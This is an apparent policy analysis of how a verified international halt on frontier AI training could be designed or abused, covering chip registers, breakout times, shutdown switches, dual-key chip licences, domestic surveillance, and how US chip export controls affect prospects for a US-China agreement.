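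Export tracking could save the most time on older chips. New chips with strong security features could take about four years to become common after developers have built the features. Scher and colleagues think technicians could instead add the features to existing chips in one to two years if authorities were already tracking those chips.

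## Turning a verification system to one state's advantage

A government that had spent years verifying a halt would know far more about its rival's AI industry than BIS knows today, and it could use that knowledge in a race if the agreement collapsed.

Governments have already done something similar with banking and the internet, as the political scientists Farrell and Newman describe in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a service with many users attracts more of them. Companies build the hubs for commercial reasons, but a government with authority over one can use it in two other ways:

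- It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.
- It can shut others out of the hub or threaten to, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Surveillance can also help a state prepare to cut off another state's supplies. Before the First World War, British military planners learned where strategic goods went and how to interrupt them because Britain was central to trade, finance and insurance.

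A government needs legal or physical control of the hub, and domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub's operator. The United States and its allies had both for the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, so they could gather information and cut countries off. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for excluding other states.

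A halt would create both conditions deliberately. The chip register would be a hub, and new laws would force companies to report to it.

### What a state could learn and control

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would have these powers over each other, and even more over everyone else. The Coalition Technical Body, which keeps the register, must give both governments all its information, a right other members don't have.

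Either government can also veto the body's decisions, including its approval of chip transfers. Transfers between members normally go through, but the draft sets no conditions on a veto, so China could stop an American company from moving chips from Texas to Ohio, and either government could hold up a delivery to India. The draft would formalize a global hierarchy like the one described in *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), which applies Farrell and Newman's theory to AI and identifies three tiers based on compute.

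| What the system collects or controls | Purpose under a halt | Possible use against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Location, number and links of chips | Checking that no cluster is missing | Choosing targets for hacking or bombing |
| Power, heat and network readings | Recognising training | Learning when a military site is busy |
| Code and data for medium-sized training runs | Approving the runs | Copying techniques and trade secrets |
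| Interviews with researchers and records of their jobs | Detecting banned research | Recruiting or threatening them |
| Approval of chip transfers | Preventing diversion | Delaying a competitor's expansion |
| Remote shutdown | Stopping a violation | Winning concessions in an unrelated dispute |

The map would add little to what is known about the largest data centers, which satellites can already find. It would reveal much more about small and military sites, including how their chips are connected.

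The draft leaves unclear whether a rival could also obtain AI models. On request, a developer must give the Technical Body copies of a model from a monitored training run. One article bars members from accessing models they did not train, while another forbids the body to withhold any information from the United States or China. Negotiators would have to decide which rule prevails.

The earlier treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It was safer in this respect, because its agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. But each government would then have to trust the agency's judgement, which MIRI's newer draft is meant to avoid.

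A state could also abuse the rules on the use of force. The draft forbids members to use an attack on AI hardware as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime, and it requires an attacker to publish its reasons. But the Executive Council decides by consensus whether an attack was justified, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

A country with fewer chips may have other ways to retaliate. According to Just Security, China controls roughly 90% of the refining capacity for rare earths, which AI chips and data centers need, and has already restricted exports. This leverage could discourage American abuse of the system, but it could also entangle the agreement in trade disputes.

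### How much warning a breakout would give

A halt that preserves AI chips also preserves the means to break it. The draft's own table shows how quickly 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the training limit:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 2 × 0.5) ≈ 10,000 seconds

A government that expelled its inspectors could pass the limit in 2.8 hours. The agreement would have gathered the chips, undamaged, into large declared sites, which makes them easier for others to watch and disable but also easier for their owner to start using again.

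Passing the limit would not in itself produce a dangerous AI, since DeepSeek's V3 already used three times as much compute. A state that wanted a decisive advantage would probably try to exceed today's frontier models, which would take longer:

| H100-equivalents working together | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
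| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |

If the earlier estimates are right, a million H100-equivalents is about a twelfth of what American data centers held at the end of 2025, but about 40% of China's stock. These times assume perfect coordination between the chips and leave out experiments. In practice, there would probably be weeks or months of warning if a state had not prepared, and less if it had its code and data ready.

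Secret preparation would also give a state a head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that rely on restrictions built into chips. If one side has already worked out how to bypass the restrictions, the other may still need longer to unlock its own chips after it detects the violation.

In Gan's model, a paused leader would be less secure if the follower had equal compute. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the agreement, but only 5.7 months two years later, because compute has grown. If the follower had as much compute as the leader from the start, it would need 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

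The follower has a different worry, which is that the leader could break out without having to catch up first. Gan assumes the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that time also shrank as compute grew, the agreement could fail sooner than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. By comparison, the pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, is supposed to last five years.

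Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, which might extend the warning time to a decade or more. They decided against it, partly because they are optimistic that verification and enforcement would stop "rogue states". There is less reason for that optimism if the state breaking out is one of the two enforcers.

### Notice and removal of chips

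Under Article XV, a member must give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year it must either move its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment to places abroad that the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring four months' notice before a member withdraws, which would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. Finke considers a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to compete and is building a data center, which has taken as little as four months. Members would need to leave quickly to stay ahead. MIRI worries more about the member that leaves, so it wants a longer notice period and wants that member to have no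 chips left when the period ends.

Other countries could enforce MIRI's rule against a small country with sanctions or, in the end, force, but it would be very hard to enforce against the United States or China. If the United States left, the rule would require it to destroy about 12 million H100-equivalents or send them somewhere that China, the only other founding Council member, had approved. A government that left in order to race would almost certainly refuse.

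### Shutdown switches and shared licences

Article VII allows remote shutdown, but only by the Executive Council, where the United States or China could veto the shutdown of its own chips. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft. Officials from both countries would install switches inside each other's clusters, which either government could use to permanently disable the other's chips.

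In theory, this favours the weaker side, since China could disable about five times as much computing capacity as it stood to lose. But the switch has to receive a command, and the state that controls the building could cut the connection or secretly remove the device. It could then disable its rival's chips and keep its own, which would give each side a reason to act first in a crisis.

A licence is harder to block because the chip stops unless it receives permission to continue. A version for two governments, adapted from a design that Ansari describes, could work like this:

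1. The factory writes both governments' public keys into permanent memory on the chip.
2. Before its licence expires, the chip generates a random number and sends it to both governments.
3. Each government signs the number with its private key if it agrees to a renewal.
4. The chip checks both signatures and continues to run. If either is missing, it stops when the old licence expires.

A shorter licence limits how much computing chips can do before they stop, but it makes ordinary services more vulnerable to interruptions. With a 30-day licence, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP before stopping. To keep them below 10^24 FLOP, the licence would have to last less than 2.8 hours, and ordinary services could shut down if a broken cable delayed renewal. Limiting operations instead of hours wouldn't help much, because a busy chatbot could use up the allowance just as quickly.

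Either government could also refuse a renewal to win a dispute over trade or Taiwan. A treaty could limit the permitted reasons for refusal, but the chips would stop even if the reason was not permitted. If renewal required signatures from any three of five governments, no single government could shut down a rival's chips. But a violator among the five could then keep its chips running with its own signature and those of two friendly governments.

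Licensing would favour the United States for years, since it has many more existing chips without the lock. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that chips with such features would take five and a half to eight years to develop and become widespread. Each country would also have to make sure that the other's chipmakers had not added a secret way around the lock.

### Foreign sites and production caps

States could also move important AI hardware to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This would give the other side some protection even if the owner ignored the notice period. But the host would have to resist pressure from a stronger country, and an American ally might not seize American chips.

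Scale is also a problem. Each H100 needs about one kilowatt, including cooling, so 12 million would need around 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Moving only the clusters best suited to training would be more realistic, but the owner would keep the rest.

Production caps would slow the decline in breakout times, but they wouldn't remove the existing advantage. If each country could only replace worn-out chips, the American lead of about five to one would become permanent. China would probably want equal allowances, and the United States could veto them.

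An agreement that caps chips also needs to limit chip factories. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. If the agreement collapsed, a country with idle factories could expand its chip stock much sooner than one that had to build them.

### Surveillance and power at home

A government could also turn the system against its own people. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", and give centralised hardware, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers as examples.

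The tracking could spread well beyond the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and around a million work for the main hardware companies. The draft lets officials monitor the employment of people who once worked on restricted topics or now work in related areas. The head of the Technical Body could widen the definition of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. A government could use a vague definition to threaten a critic who worked in AI.

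If small clusters were moved to shared sites, a government that supervised those sites could cut off a university or newspaper it disliked. It could also keep using existing AI for surveillance, since the agreement limits creating new models much more than using existing ones.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is far more dangerous. They expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give countries time to create better institutions. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

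This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. But Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that developers will learn to control it in time. If they are right, probably nobody will control the superintelligence, and the case for accepting the surveillance depends mainly on preventing extinction. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is small has much less reason to accept the surveillance.

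The reply also compares the plan with an unrestricted race, although governments have other choices, such as the halt proposals that begin oversight at 100 or 1,000 H100s. These would affect fewer organisations than the plan but would allow larger training runs.

Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. These examples show that such powers are feasible, but not that governments use them well. Under a 1951 law, US agencies have imposed secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography. The government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*, so the courts have never settled whether it can treat privately developed nuclear information as secret from the start.

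International control would protect governments from each other better than it would protect citizens. The United States and China would each want the other to watch its researchers closely, so neither would have much reason to object to excessive monitoring. Officials from a researcher's own country could sit in on interviews with foreign inspectors. This might keep the inspectors from intimidating the researcher, but it would make it harder for the researcher to report a secret government project. The draft's promise of asylum for whistleblowers would help those who managed to leave.

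Domestic limits may offer better protection. Farrell and Newman note that people often resist new powers against foreign enemies because they fear their own government will use them at home. European privacy laws, for example, limit what internet companies can collect or keep, which makes it harder for European governments to use those companies for surveillance. A law could require a court order before cloud companies handed over their customers' names. Legislators could also make the monitoring powers expire with the agreement, so a government that left the agreement to race would need new authority to keep using them.

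## Whether chip controls make an agreement more or less likely

A tracking system could meet the technical needs of a halt but make one harder to negotiate, if building it convinced the Chinese government that the United States only wanted to hold China back. Conversely, export controls that give Chinese inspectors no role might still give China a reason to negotiate.

Chip controls can mean denial, which is refusing to sell chips to China or rent them to its companies, or tracking, which is checking where chips go after a sale. A government can do either without the other, and a Chinese objection to one isn't always an objection to both.

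### A lead that buys time to slow down

The best-known argument that controls make a slowdown possible comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

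Chips matter most for the second step, because democracies might slow down before China has agreed to anything. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, or Chinese projects could overtake them. He therefore also asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

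The limit is easy to calculate if both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of the follower's speed:

months until the follower catches up = *L* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A developer with a 12-month lead can work at half speed for 24 months, or at three-quarters speed for 48 months, before a rival working at full speed catches up. Either way, it ends up 12 months behind where it would have been, and slowing down more gently can't make the total delay longer than the original lead.

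Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, just enough for such a delay. But leads can shrink suddenly. Anthropic estimated in written answers to the U.S. Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. A government planning a 12-month slowdown would have had to abandon it halfway.

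Supporters of controls interpret R1 differently, because DeepSeek probably bought the H800s used to train it before the United States restricted them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor the United States could control. That may be right, but the length of the lead is still uncertain.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would give up the US lead altogether. At best, Amodei's plan could give supporters of a halt a year or two to negotiate one.

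No US law requires AI companies to use the lead this way, either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials can't easily tell whether Washington will use its lead to be cautious or to dominate.

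Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could prompt China to act first, perhaps against Taiwan, if its leaders believed that American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger lead always makes an agreement safer to pursue.

### Controls as something to trade

Washington could also use controls as bargaining leverage, relaxing them in return for Chinese declarations or inspections.

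Governments have already made trades of this kind. In July 2025, Bessent said the United States had used the H20 chip in its trade negotiations with China. That November, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. A month later, President Trump allowed H200 sales in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision to sell advanced* (2026).

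These cases show that controls are negotiable, but the United States traded them for minerals and money, not for inspections or limits on AI. The rare-earth deal also shows a drawback of creating leverage, since China had responded by creating its own.

It is unclear how much China would concede to get the chips on offer. In January 2026, sources told Reuters that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s. Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China under the new policy by November, and Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". Yet Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to smuggle and rent better chips. They seem to want American hardware more than their government wants them to have it, so Washington probably has more leverage with newer chips, cloud access and chipmaking equipment than with the H200.

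The two arguments for controls also conflict. The United States can use controls as leverage only if it is willing to sell chips, which would shrink the lead that the controls are meant to protect. If Beijing believes Washington will never relax the controls, it has little reason to offer concessions to get them relaxed.

A simpler argument is that controls reduce the number of countries and machines an agreement has to cover, which makes it easier to verify, whatever anyone's motives were. If all 400,000 approved H200s had arrived, they would have added about a sixth to China's stock of compute at the end of 2025. This is the strongest argument that denying China chips helps efforts to halt AI development, but it applies only if China doesn't replace the missing chips with its own.

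### The H20 summons and what followed

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and provide documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking on exported chips, and statements by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

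While the Chip Security Act was still a bill, Chinese officials were already using it as a reason to distrust American hardware. This is the clearest evidence that tracking can look like espionage.

But tracking was probably not their only concern, or even the main one. The summons came about two weeks after Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume. In between, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times later reported that the remarks had angered Chinese officials. Over the following months, the restrictions spread well beyond the H20:

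| Date | Reported Chinese action |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Officials discourage companies from buying the H20, especially for government work |
| September 2025 | The internet regulator tells large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D |
| November 2025 | Officials tell state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips |
| January 2026 | Beijing approves H200 purchases by some large companies |

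China's decisions fit a policy of supporting its own chipmakers, with exceptions for companies that badly need compute. If the government had feared only one compromised chip, it would have had little reason to bar all foreign AI chips from state-funded sites. It also probably wouldn't have approved 400,000 H200s if it had believed that every Nvidia chip had a backdoor. Its security fears may have been real for military and government systems, but elsewhere they may have been a convenient justification for restrictions.

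Tracking would be harder to defend now than in July 2025. Nvidia has working software that reports chips' locations, Congress may soon require such checks, and US officials have reportedly hidden trackers in shipments. China could cite all of these in a future complaint.

### Whether controls speed up China's own chip production

Nvidia and other opponents of tighter controls argue that denying chips to China pushes it towards making its own. This would be a bigger problem for a halt than for a trade dispute, because American sales records would not cover the Chinese-made chips.

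Rhodium Group, a research firm, published estimates on December 2 that show how much depends on this point. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington channels Chinese demand through American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200s. The last column below converts each 2030 gap into time, assuming that Chinese compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year:

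| US policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Time for China to reach the US level of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent through American companies | Grows slowly | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 1.7 years |
| Rent through American companies | Grows quickly | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.1 years |
| Strict controls | Grows slowly | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 3.0 years |
| Strict controls | Grows quickly | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 1.7 years |

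Strict controls give the United States a larger lead than rentals do if Chinese chip production grows at the same speed under either policy. But if strict controls made production grow fast instead of slowly, the 2030 gap would be 5 to 1, the same as with rentals and slow growth. Compared with rentals, strict controls would then give the United States a much larger lead in 2027 but no extra lead in 2030, and more of China's chips would be outside American records.

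The evidence that controls have this effect is mixed. China set up its main state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan a year later, well before the 2022 controls. American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 made the programme much more urgent. Loosening controls hasn't reversed the programme. When the United States allowed H20 and then H200 sales, Beijing limited purchases instead of returning to American suppliers.

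Controls therefore probably strengthened China's push for self-reliance, but relaxing them now would do little to stop it. That weakens the case for selling chips to China to keep it dependent. It also means negotiators should plan for a large stock of Chinese-made chips whatever the US government decides about controls.

### Chinese views on slowing down and verification

China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan quotes the statement and summarises a *Global Times* report in which three Chinese researchers criticised the essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei advocated restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead, while accepting that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted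 that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The *Global Times* is a state-run newspaper, so the experts it quotes aren't a fair sample of Chinese opinion. Still, Xiang's description of the plan is largely accurate, and an American reader would probably object to a Chinese plan of the same design.

Some people who are worried about AI feel a similar distrust. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a viral post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year and describes joining a "cruel arms race" because other companies would continue without him. But he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and a slowdown that preserved an American lead would not address that concern.

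Chinese scholars have been more open to verification when it applies to everyone. In an analysis of Anthropic's position, a centre at Fudan University describes a conditional, collective pause "subject to effective verification", and infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. In Venice in September 2024, senior Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in calling for research into how states could verify safety claims, potentially including each other's.

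Neither amounts to support for a chip register that American officials could read. The Chinese government has said much more in public about American chip controls than about how to verify limits on compute. That could be because it opposes verification, or because nobody has offered China a system in which it would be an equal inspector.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, an article in The Cairo Review, traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage AI through chips. Proposals for verifying a halt start from the same idea, so Chinese officials could easily see them as the next stage of containment.

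### Where US-China talks stand

The two governments have talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year, even as controls tightened:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | At a summit in Beijing, the two sides agree to new talks on AI safety |
| September | Officials discuss AI during trade consultations. At a summit in Washington, the leaders set up an AI dialogue and agree to a channel for reporting incidents |
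| November 16 | The United States announces its rule on remote access to chips |
| November 19 | The leaders meet in Shenzhen on the day the rule takes effect |
| Mid-December | They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say that US-China AI talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to continue the talks, but Chinese officials might see this as confirmation that safety talks are a form of intelligence gathering.

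The September commitments were modest. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to the second essay.

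In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. This resembles the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The announced commitments don't include inspections, chip registers or limits on training.

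*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips remain unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls to test the détente. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or a more transactional approach.

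China sometimes breaks off security talks in protest, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. But it didn't cancel the Shenzhen summit over the remote-access rule, so controls don't rule out talks or general promises. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, though, is easy to make and exposes no secrets, so it is almost no evidence of whether China would let American inspectors into a data center while Washington was restricting its access to chips.

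### Observations that would tell the arguments apart

| Observation | Would suggest that controls help | Would suggest that controls hurt |
|---|---|---|
| What China offers in return for easier access to chips | Declarations or inspections | Nothing, or only trade concessions |
| What American companies do with a larger lead | They slow down in ways that outsiders can check | They continue at full speed |
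| Chinese chip investment after controls loosen | It continues as before, so controls weren't driving it | It falls as companies return to American chips |
| China's response if the United States also tracks its own chips | It agrees to a joint trial | It still treats the system as espionage |

The third test has partly happened, and the result so far favours supporters of controls. It isn't conclusive, because the H200 was already an older chip, the licences came with conditions, and buyers may have expected the US government to reverse its policy again. A longer, more stable period of permitted sales would be a better test, though supporters of an American lead would consider it harmful.

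The second test is the most important for Amodei's argument, and the United States could pass it without China's cooperation. If American companies slowed down under rules that outsiders could verify, Chinese officials would have some evidence that the United States was using its lead to be more cautious. Xiang's reading of the policy would look correct if controls kept tightening and nobody slowed down.

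The remaining tests can't be run until the United States makes China an offer. As far as anyone outside the talks can tell, it has never proposed trading chip access for verification, so it is too early to conclude that China would refuse.

### Designs that could limit the harm

The most useful change would be to require American data centers to register their chips and answer the same location pings. The United States could then describe tracking as a standard for all AI chips instead of a way to watch foreigners. But China would learn nothing from a register that only BIS could read, so the United States should also offer to exchange national chip totals.

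Publishing the method would answer part of the backdoor complaint. Nvidia has already made Fleet Intelligence open source, but an owner also needs to know that a chip runs the published code and nothing else. Nvidia could release software that outsiders can rebuild and compare with the installed version, and invite Chinese laboratories to test it. The laboratories would still have to trust the hardware, so some suspicion would remain.

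Congress could also prohibit remote shutdown in any system used for location checks. The Chinese regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, and a clear ban would make it harder to conflate the two. A halt might later need shutdown switches, but both governments would then have to agree to them openly.

Chips sold legally to China need a different rule. Pinging an H200 in Beijing from an American server would provoke the most suspicion and add little security. The chip is already in China legally, so there is no smuggling into the country to detect, and pings are too imprecise to show whether the buyer has passed it to a military laboratory in the same city. The United States could exempt these chips from pings and instead ask buyers for periodic inventories, perhaps checked by an auditor both governments accept.

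Finally, Washington could publish what China would receive for each step toward verification. Cloud access may be a better first offer than chips, because a provider can withdraw it if China stops cooperating, and the hardware stays where inspectors can count it. For example, Chinese companies might get licenses to rent more compute after Beijing declared its largest data centers and let inspectors visit one.

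The arrangement would shrink the US lead. In Rhodium Group's rental scenario, the lead falls to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. Someone who mainly wants the United States to win the race would probably refuse, but someone who wants a halt could reasonably accept a smaller lead in return for the first Chinese data that American inspectors were able to check.
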